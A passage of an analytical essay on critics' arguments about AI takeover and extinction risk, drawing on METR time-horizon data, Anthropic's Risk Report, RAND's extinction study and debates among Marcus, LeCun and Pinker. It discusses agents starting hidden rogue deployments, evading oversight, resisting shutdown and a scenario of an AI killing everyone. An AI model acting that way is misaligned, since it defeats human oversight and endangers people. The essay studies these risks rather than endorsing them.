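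The horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, to about 12 hours at 50% in early 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November it had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of that update says that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some of these capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that the original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months.

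If that rate continued from 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the summer of 2028. A critic might object that nobody would attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of failing, though those odds would be bad enough for humanity. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours only about ten months later.

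METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve that far gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, although the system can often do two hours of work. The 99% horizon would need only about eight doublings to reach GPT-5's current 50% horizon, which would take less than three years at the same pace. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

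There are good reasons not to rely on these extrapolations. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks do get harder as expected. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in a model's success rate could also greatly change an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and the 30-second figure is even less certain.

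METR may also be holding AI to a standard that people don't meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people fail at long tasks too, and proposes comparing a model's reliability with that of METR's human testers. By this measure, time horizons have risen much more steeply. People who have seized power also made plenty of mistakes, and succeeded because they recovered from them or because their opponents made more.

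But METR's tasks are unlike a takeover in ways that favor AI. They are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

### The same argument with a date attached

Safety evaluators also argue that today's systems are too limited to take over, but they specify which systems they mean. For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI can't yet cause a loss of control covers only the systems of early 2026. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are much the same abilities that critics who argue from unreliability say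 AI lacks. A system that could plan and hide its actions well would get through more steps and have fewer visible failures.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models up to July 15. In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It later claims that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. One limitation it lists is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in this report.

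METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

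So METR called the risk low mainly because capabilities were limited, which is much the same reason the critics give. If capabilities stopped being limited, METR would have few reasons left for its judgment, but a critic who also argues that these systems have no motive to take over would still have that argument.

METR has made several judgments of this kind. Its review of an earlier Anthropic report relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they use internally for the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, according to its June progress report to supporters (METR, 2026).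 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research.

| Systems covered | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Anthropic's report, in METR's review | sabotage risk very low but not negligible |
| Internal agents at four companies, February 16 to March 16, 2026 | METR | could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment |
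| Anthropic's models up to July 15, 2026 | Jurkovic and colleagues | misalignment risk low, mainly because capabilities are limited |
| The same models | METR | catastrophic risk from automated research low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The entry for early 2026 shows that the argument had already narrowed, because an agent that can start a rogue deployment can take some of the first steps toward a takeover. The argument then has to be that systems are too unreliable for the later steps, such as keeping the deployment hidden for months and using it to gain resources.

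People disagree about how long those later steps will remain out of reach. In its November study of Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and, The Indian Express reports, saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Still, even researchers who worry about takeover usually think the worst risks are a few years away. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the study, and Cotra says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

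The best recent case on the other side is Naam's November critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared METR's chart, and forecasts that build on it, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work was much messier than the benchmark tasks, and the tasks that AI could complete were far shorter than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

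A takeover would be about as messy as a task can be, because people would be trying to prevent it, so Naam's figures are probably a better guide than METR's chart to how soon an AI could carry one out by itself. METR's chart may be a better guide to how soon AI could do most of the programming and testing in AI research, where tasks are tidier. If that research produced successors with better judgment, progress on tidy tasks could eliminate AI's weakness on messy ones. The failed research projects and useless evaluations of 2026 suggest that this hasn't happened yet, and they support the incapacity premise better than any calculation that assumes a fixed error rate.

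## Why critics who warn of misuse still think extinction unlikely

Some critics who call LLMs too unreliable to take over also call them dangerous now. In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, but about two months later he didn't sign the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told AFP that he wasn't very concerned about extinction, "at least for now," because the scenarios weren't concrete enough, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*. These positions can seem contradictory, because systems too weak to fear shouldn't require a pause.

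### Mediocre AI with too much access

There is no contradiction if danger doesn't depend mainly on intelligence. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus argued in 2023 that it depends more on power, which is often a matter of access. He wrote that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He used the term "MAI risk" for the danger from mediocre AI, which is unreliable but is used by huge numbers of people and connected to the outside world. The startup Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software, although the models still made things up. Marcus still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI.

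He also worried about criminals. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just published a report on how they might use LLMs to write phishing messages faster and in greater numbers, imitate a particular person's style, or spread propaganda. Marcus feared that propaganda and terrorism aided by LLMs could lead to nuclear war, or to the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid. He gave AFP a similar example: someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates. In these scenarios people escalate the conflict, so the AI doesn't have to plan a war.

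Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accepted that AI could be involved in millions of deaths but called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They thought that with autonomous nuclear weapons, a flawed and not very intelligent system was more likely to cause a disaster than a superintelligent one. An error by a system that screens missile warnings could start a war, whereas an error by an agent secretly trying to take over helps people because it may expose the agent.

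Marcus had tweeted about a 1% chance of AI killing everyone. He explained in the essay that the number was only a thought experiment and that the real probability was unknown but not zero.

### Why a grave attack would leave survivors

If access matters more than intelligence, a mediocre system with enough access might kill a great many people. A critic who still puts the chance of extinction near zero then needs the limited-harm premise. Marcus defended this premise in a May 2025 debate with Liron Shapira, which he summarized two months later. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he wrote that people are genetically diverse, geographically diverse and remarkably resourceful. He thought a catastrophe was likely but extinction was vanishingly unlikely.

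These qualities protect people in different ways. Genetic diversity makes it likely that some people will resist any one disease, and distance protects people on remote islands from a disaster that starts in a city. Resourcefulness matters more afterwards, when the survivors have to find food and avoid infection. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Any single attack or accident will miss some people.
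2. Some of those people will be able to live through what follows.
3. Nobody, human or machine, will go on to find and kill them.
4. So AI's harms will stop short of extinction.

Critics seldom state the third step, but the argument fails without it. Marcus used a form of the no-motive premise for this step. He thought AI was unlikely to be malicious, at least any time soon. He was more afraid of bad actors, but expected people to stop most of their plots eventually. Home-made biological weapons, for instance, might do a lot of damage but come nowhere near killing everyone.

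### How Marcus reached 3%

By July 2025 Marcus had raised his P(doom) to "maybe 3%," much higher than a month earlier. He was reacting to the release of Grok 4 by Elon Musk's company xAI, which he called a train wreck, rather than to any advance in AI. Grok kept producing antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation of why it had called itself "MechaHitler" suggested that a few small changes could have huge, unpredicted effects. Marcus inferred that xAI's main method of alignment was trial and error. Musk said at the launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

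Marcus wrote that wrecking the planet might take a very powerful person with global reach, devoted followers, influence over governments, a taste for risk and a reckless indifference to humanity. It might also take a "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)" AI that this person couldn't fully control. He thought Musk fit the description. Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and the Washington Post had reported that the US Defense Department was starting to use Grok.

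If Marcus's low estimate had depended only on the incapacity premise, such a bad release should have reassured him. It alarmed him because he was thinking about access and control, as he had been in 2023. He could also keep the no-motive premise, because in his new scenario a person is reckless and the AI might do the damage by accident.

But Marcus's 3% estimate is still low partly because of AI's capabilities and timing. He went no higher in part because he thought Grok was far from AGI and hardly smart enough to plan world domination. He also thought Musk had almost no chance of deploying a billion robots by the end of the decade, and not much more chance in the decade after that. Marcus should therefore raise his estimate if advanced AI and a billion robots both arrived by 2035, though his reasons don't indicate by how much. His doubt about the robots has held up so far. Scripps News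 reported in September 2026 that Musk had repeatedly missed his own schedule for selling the Optimus robot to consumers. The 3% estimate has no deadline, so it is compatible with Marcus's September 2026 post about extinction by 2030.

### Critics who reject the question

Marcus disputes how high P(doom) is, while Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to asking for an estimate at all. Their book, *The AI Con*, opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their P(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call P(doom) "the wrong metric and the wrong framing" because, they say, the estimates come from fantasy rather than data. They think it distracts powerful people from harm to actual people.

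Bender and Hanna's examples are mostly mediocre systems with too much influence. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition search had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a thief. Three years later, the same kind of mistake led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. They also describe apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a system called the Gospel that the Israeli army used to greatly increase the number of targets it selected in Gaza. Marcus would probably count most of these as cases of MAI risk.

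They give no probability of extinction, not even zero, either in that opening chapter or in their interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. In the interview, Hanna again calls P(doom) the wrong question. Bender argues that predictions of doom are another kind of hype, because saying a product might kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. She also complains that people excuse AI's present faults by pointing to what it will do later, and says nobody sells a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by promising that a later model will get 50.

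The limits of current language models are a good reason to doubt a company's sales claims, but a weaker reason to think extinction unlikely, because that estimate depends on what future systems can do. The argument that extinction warnings are hype has a similar weakness, since a warning can help a company's marketing and still be true.

Lennard (2026) notes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the heads of several AI companies warned of existential risk in September, just as opposition was growing to data centers and to AI in classrooms. This timing is a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it applies less well to Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the risk, or to Coxon, who resigned. Even without the executives' testimony, the other evidence might support a high or a low estimate.

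People often group Timnit Gebru with Bender and Hanna. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research, and wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Bender and two others. She and Joy Buolamwini also showed that facial analysis systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She endorsed *The AI Con*, praising its account of what AI is and isn't, but her endorsement gives no estimate of extinction risk. In a 2023 interview that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* cites, Hinton said that her concerns differed from his and were not "existentially serious." His remark is about the harms she studies, so it can't be used as her estimate of the danger he fears.

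None of the three has to rely on the limited-harm premise. If they regard rogue AI as a story that serves the industry, they don't need to argue that some people would survive an attack by one.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers can test parts of the limited-harm premise without knowing much about AI. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND did this in a 2025 study, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to describe one. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they defined extinction as the death of every human being.

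| Method | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | too few weapons to kill everyone | no plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | isolated communities | can't be ruled out |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | making enough of them in secret | a true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

The nuclear result may be the most surprising, since Scripps News describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing all human life. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all the world's usable farmland. An AI would also struggle to launch them. Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public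 internet, and that somebody had to carry the Stuxnet worm into Iran's on a USB drive. But Stuxnet did get in, so the security of an isolated facility still depends on the people who work there.

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to kill almost everyone. If it killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people, about 830,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100% of people, but people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would need a way to reach them.

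The third method came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis." The report also warns that an attacker might combine methods, for example by launching nuclear weapons at pandemic survivors, and that a small remaining population could die out in the next natural disaster.

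So the premise holds well for accidents and single attacks, but less well for an attacker who keeps going until nobody is left. RAND found that an AI would need to do four things to cause extinction: have that as its aim, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI that can do all four, perhaps unintentionally. A cult could have the same aim, but its members would find it hard to stay alive long enough to achieve it.

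Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. People will still live on remote islands in 2050, but AI may no longer depend on human maintainers by then. If Musk ever built his tens of billions of robots, they could keep the power stations running and also reach the islands, so Marcus was right to let them affect his estimate. The limited-harm premise therefore depends somewhat on timelines, because part of the protection comes from the weakness of today's robots.

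The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about these dangers, thought RAND had tested the wrong thing. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), points out that conquerors rarely need to kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method, however slow.

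This reply identifies a real gap, since being numerous and scattered protects people much less once they have lost control. One commenter objected that it changes the question, because RAND had deliberately studied direct methods of extinction. The reply also depends on a takeover, so it doesn't show that criminals with a chatbot could kill everyone, and a critic can answer it with the incapacity or no-motive premise.

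### From a design to a working virus

The argument over misuse in September 2026 was mostly about viruses. In Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die*, the economist Noah Smith imagines a rejected teenager in 2029 who asks an LLM without safeguards to destroy the human race. The LLM designs 100 versions of the covid virus and orders them from an unlicensed lab, and the teenager sprays them around a shopping mall. Five are both deadly and slow to cause symptoms, so most people are infected before anyone notices. Smith puts the chance that terrorists using AI and biology will bring down civilization at about 10%.

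Even in this story, 5% of people get antiviral drugs in time and another 5% are naturally resistant, so about 830 million people would survive, although Smith expects them to return to Neolithic conditions. Someone could accept his 10% estimate and still put the probability of extinction close to zero.

Several people with biology experience doubted that the story would get that far. 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider article, quotes Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesizers and worked on engineering viruses. Levskaya said that somebody would have to assemble the sequence in a lab, produce virus particles, and then test extensively whether the virus could copy itself, spread and evade the immune system. Nobody can design those properties on a computer alone.

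Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the model collapse. He also told Scripps News that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and he thinks such weapons remain rare because governments control the supplies. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw (2026) cites a reply to Smith by Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally. Wilke thinks physics and biology make it unlikely that a virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious.

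In *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, Wain-Hobson reports that researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They built 285 of the designs, and 16 (5.6%) worked. That rate is high enough for anyone who can test the results, and it is close to the five in 100 that Smith imagined. But designing a virus that kills people would be much harder. The AI had learned from 14,266 genomes in a single group of bacterial viruses, and Wain-Hobson expects there would be very little data on how an animal virus comes to spread efficiently between humans. A terrorist also couldn't find out in advance how well a virus would spread through a population.

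The usual answer is that better models will weaken these limits, and some evidence suggests they already are. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic lab and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. After Anthropic published examples of biological misuse in September, the virologist Marc Eloit said he hadn't seen any that required AI. But Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes him as adding that AI puts the methods within reach of more people and might discover new ways to make viruses more virulent. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that many people already ask AI which lab experiments to run, and that he could easily imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into building and releasing a virus.

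Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are rare partly because the few people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence to carry them out.

Better models could therefore make a terrible pandemic much more likely without making extinction much more likely. Elif, the invented forecaster who worries about misuse, gave grave misuse a 2% chance of killing everyone. If better models led her to raise her estimate of grave misuse from 50% to 75%, her estimate of extinction would rise from 1% to 1.5%. Even if she were certain that grave misuse would happen, her estimate of extinction would be only 2%, unless she also changed her mind about how likely such misuse is to kill everyone.

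### Which warnings fit a doubt about capability

Fraud and virus design are both misuse, but virus design requires a much more reliable model. It is therefore more consistent for a critic who doubts that LLMs are reliable to warn about fraud than about virus design.

| Harm | What the model must do | Effect of frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | write many convincing messages | small, since each failure costs little |
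| Propaganda | write persuasive text, true or not | small |
| Misplaced trust | seem good enough for people to rely on it | makes the harm worse |
| Helping a novice make a new pathogen | give correct guidance through a long, difficult process | prevents many attempts |

Phishing can succeed even when most attempts fail. If a criminal uses an LLM to send a million phishing messages and only one in 1,000 works, he still has 1,000 victims. Making a virus is more like the long plan in the argument about takeover, where one unrepaired error can ruin everything that follows. Someone who doesn't trust LLMs to get through 50 steps of ordinary office work shouldn't expect them to guide a teenager through as many steps of virology.

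The conflict is smaller if the user is an expert. A trained virologist can recognize a bad suggestion and ignore it, so even an unreliable model might save her time. An amateur can't do this, much like A when the octopus approved her catapult. An unreliable model is therefore most useful to experts, who need its help least, and the fear Amodei describes depends on models becoming reliable enough for everyone else.

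Marcus's warnings mostly pass this test. The uses he quoted from Europol were fraud, impersonation, propaganda, and looking up information that might help terrorists. His nuclear war scenario depends on people making mistakes, and someone could deliberately spread a pathogen that no LLM had designed. If he did expect LLMs to teach amateurs to make new pathogens, he would have to accept that they can do long and difficult technical work. Their unreliability would then be a weaker argument that they couldn't carry out a takeover, although he could still argue that people would survive the pathogens.

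### Smaller harms that add up

Each disaster discussed so far has a single main cause, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes one sudden catastrophe, *decisive* risk. In *accumulative* risk, smaller kinds of damage from many ordinary AI systems add up until one more shock causes a permanent collapse.

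She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake news and videos have made public debate almost impossible, hackers get into homes through refrigerators and mirrors, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust each other or their governments enough to organize a response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

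The connections between the harms matter more than any one of them. In an invented example, five systems, such as the power grid and the banks, each have a 10% chance of failing badly in a given decade. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together about once in 100,000 decades. If they fail in a chain, with each failure raising the chance of the next to 50%, that happens about once in 160 decades. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities of her own, but estimating each harm separately could miss most of the danger.

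Most of the damage in her story comes from harms that Bender and Hanna already write about, including surveillance, false information and the loss of secure jobs. She thinks her account could help reconcile people who worry about such harms with people who worry about extinction. It would also give the critics a reason to raise their P(doom) even if LLMs don't improve. Unreliable systems might make an accumulative catastrophe more likely, since errors in one can spread to others that depend on it.

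Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to covid, when a health crisis in one region quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread around the world, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most countries recovered from the economic disruption within a few years. It is even weaker evidence that humanity would die out, because people who grow their own food on a remote island depend much less on the power grid than people in a city.

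Her argument therefore matters most to someone whose P(doom) includes permanent collapse. The survivors in RAND's analysis would be a reason for that person to lower their estimate only if those survivors could eventually rebuild. Marcus's point about resourcefulness is some reason to think they could, but his points about genetic diversity and distance explain only why they would survive.

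## What critics say about risk once advanced AI is granted

Critics of language models rarely estimate what the risk would be if advanced AI existed, but Marcus and others have made statements that bear on what they would believe in that case. These statements are a rough substitute for conditional estimates. In September 2026, for example, Marcus considered an opponent like a superintelligence that looks for people who survived a pandemic on a remote island. Such an opponent would put the survivors in more danger.

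### Marcus on motive, shutdown and extinction

In his post about Coxon, Marcus says he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon. He presumes they will become superintelligent but says they aren't yet, and he adds that people might simply unplug them. Even if machines had the motive and the intelligence, and people failed to unplug them, he thinks someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last human.

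Marcus's doubt about superintelligence is that it will arrive soon, a position he has also defended elsewhere. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he called forecasts of imminent AGI "widely off the mark." Talking Points Memo quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, this doubt would be gone, and his doubt about motive would be weaker because he limited it to the near future. But he put no time limit on his doubts about unplugging and extermination.

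An estimate could stay low even after advanced AI arrives if several things must go wrong before everyone dies. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence has a 50% chance of seeking control, that people then have a 50% chance of failing to switch it off, and that it then has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 2.5%, close to the 3% that Marcus gave in 2025. But the last step depends on the one before it, because a machine that has defeated every attempt to switch it off is probably very capable and has time to kill everyone. If the chance of the last step is 50% instead of 10%, the total is 12.5%.

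Marcus says he has never seen anyone on the alarmed side explain the last step, extinction itself, with any sophistication. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds its account of extinction weak. Still, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. In September he complained that writers on the alarmed side underrate people and know nothing about war, even though they are imagining a war between humans and machines.

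Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a detailed story of human extinction from "AI 2027," a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the story, a superintelligent AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the people who are left in bunkers and submarines. The drones matter because Marcus's argument that some people would survive assumes that nobody will go looking for them.

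The scenario's detail doesn't make it likely, and it requires an AI that already controls factories and drones on an enormous scale. Marcus could object that robots won't be ready by 2030, but that would be another objection about timing. If he granted both superintelligence and plenty of robots, he would have to rely more on the argument that people would notice the factories and stop them.

When asked how an AI would defeat people, alarmed researchers often point to chess, where someone playing the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact plan. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start this contest with all the weapons, power stations and factories. The comparison fits much better once people have handed many of these over to AI.

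Marcus also wants less talk of extinction for a reason that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. He thinks such talk has made investors more eager to fund OpenAI and Anthropic, and he calls the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous. LeCun told Forlini nearly the opposite, that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." Both could be right, since warnings that excite investors can frighten customers, but neither claim affects the probability of extinction.

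### LeCun on machines that people design

In Forlini's article, LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. The headline applies his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but he used it about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He gave more of his reasons in Seoul on October 12, at a discussion of industrial AI that the Korean news site iNews24 covered. He called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development.

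One reason LeCun gave was that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. That reason no longer applies once we assume advanced AI. He added that current systems only reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because AI research draws heavily on both. If AI already does original work in those two fields, it might help build the successor he says is missing.

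He also said that AI progresses gradually, in several fields at once, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule over people. This reason does apply after advanced AI arrives, because people could correct the faults of each system before building a stronger one. But gradual progress can still be fast. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in three years. Gradual progress helps only if people can fix problems as fast as new ones appear, and it doesn't prevent people from handing over control a little at a time.

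LeCun then compared AI to aviation and said that with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jets. Jets are very safe partly because investigators studied decades of crashes and changed the designs. Learning from accidents works for AI as long as the accidents are small enough, but it fails if the first serious one is a takeover. LeCun's claim also depends on labs following proper standards, and he says that many labs don't understand basic cybersecurity, so his reassurance may not cover the AI they are building.

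A longer-standing part of his case is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have this desire because of their evolutionary history as primates, and that an AI wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in. This is the no-motive premise, and it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

The usual answer is that an AI could seek control without wanting it for its own sake. An agent told to cure a disease has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't cure anything afterwards, and to gather money and computers, because they help. LeCun responds by proposing a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system would use a world model to plan actions that meet its objectives. Its designers would fix some of these objectives in advance as guardrails, such as not hurting people.

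Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined an early version of that design in 2023 and argued that it left unsolved a central problem, how to write objectives that would make the machine behave well. To follow an objective like "don't hurt people", a machine needs some way to measure harm, and a clever planner may find actions that score well on that measure and still hurt people. LeCun also told the Seoul audience that future robots should be able to do things nobody trained them to do. That would make them more useful but also make it harder to check in advance that the guardrails work.

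LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on the guardrails working. In a debate against Yoshua Bengio, he accepted that human-level AI is coming but said that people wouldn't build it if it was dangerous. The events of September 2026 are evidence against this. According to Coxon and Hubinger, people at leading AI companies sincerely believe that what they are building might kill everyone. LeCun thinks such people are deluded about the danger, but if they keep building it despite that belief, they aren't following the rule his argument relies on.

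Under this argument, a low estimate also depends on other people's caution. A bridge may be unlikely to collapse because engineers inspect it every year, so the low risk is no reason to stop the inspections. Similarly, if AI is unlikely to cause extinction because people will refuse to build dangerous versions, someone has to find out which versions are dangerous.

### Jordan on the road to superintelligence

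Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at the French research institute Inria, says in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that the concept of superintelligence is not absurd, but that the term comes from science fiction. He thinks society needs to talk about far-fetched things from time to time, but that such talk does great harm when it becomes the dominant discourse.

Jordan did dispute one argument for expecting superintelligence, which he attributed to Hinton. In Jordan's version, the argument is that we know how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. We could then make as many copies as we liked and combine what they learned, which would lead to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps was credible.

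At least one of the claims is plausible, since developers already train large models by running many copies on different data and pooling what they learn. The claim about the brain is much more doubtful, but the argument may not need it, since nobody built LLMs by copying a brain. The weakest step is probably the one from pooled learning to exponential growth, because a million copies could all learn much the same things. Jordan's objections apply to one route to superintelligence and don't show what he would expect if somebody reached it by another.

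Jordan's view of the Hugging Face incident is close to LeCun's. He blamed bad engineering and said OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. But if AI companies are this careless, that is a reason to worry more about what they will do with stronger systems. Jordan also describes people like Coxon as naive and eager for attention, which is at most a reason to give their testimony less weight.

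### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted predictions of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Alexander, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Instead, he published an open letter with four arguments, which Alexander answered on his blog.

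Pinker argues that the pessimists misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to smart people to AI, and finally to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know more about the world than it has learned from observation and experiment.

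Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that a model will eventually surpass humans, and his case for concern needs no deeper theory of intelligence than that. He reminded Pinker of an argument they had in 2022. In his account of it, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Early models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, but later models overcame that weakness too.

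Alexander also gave evidence that different mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores.

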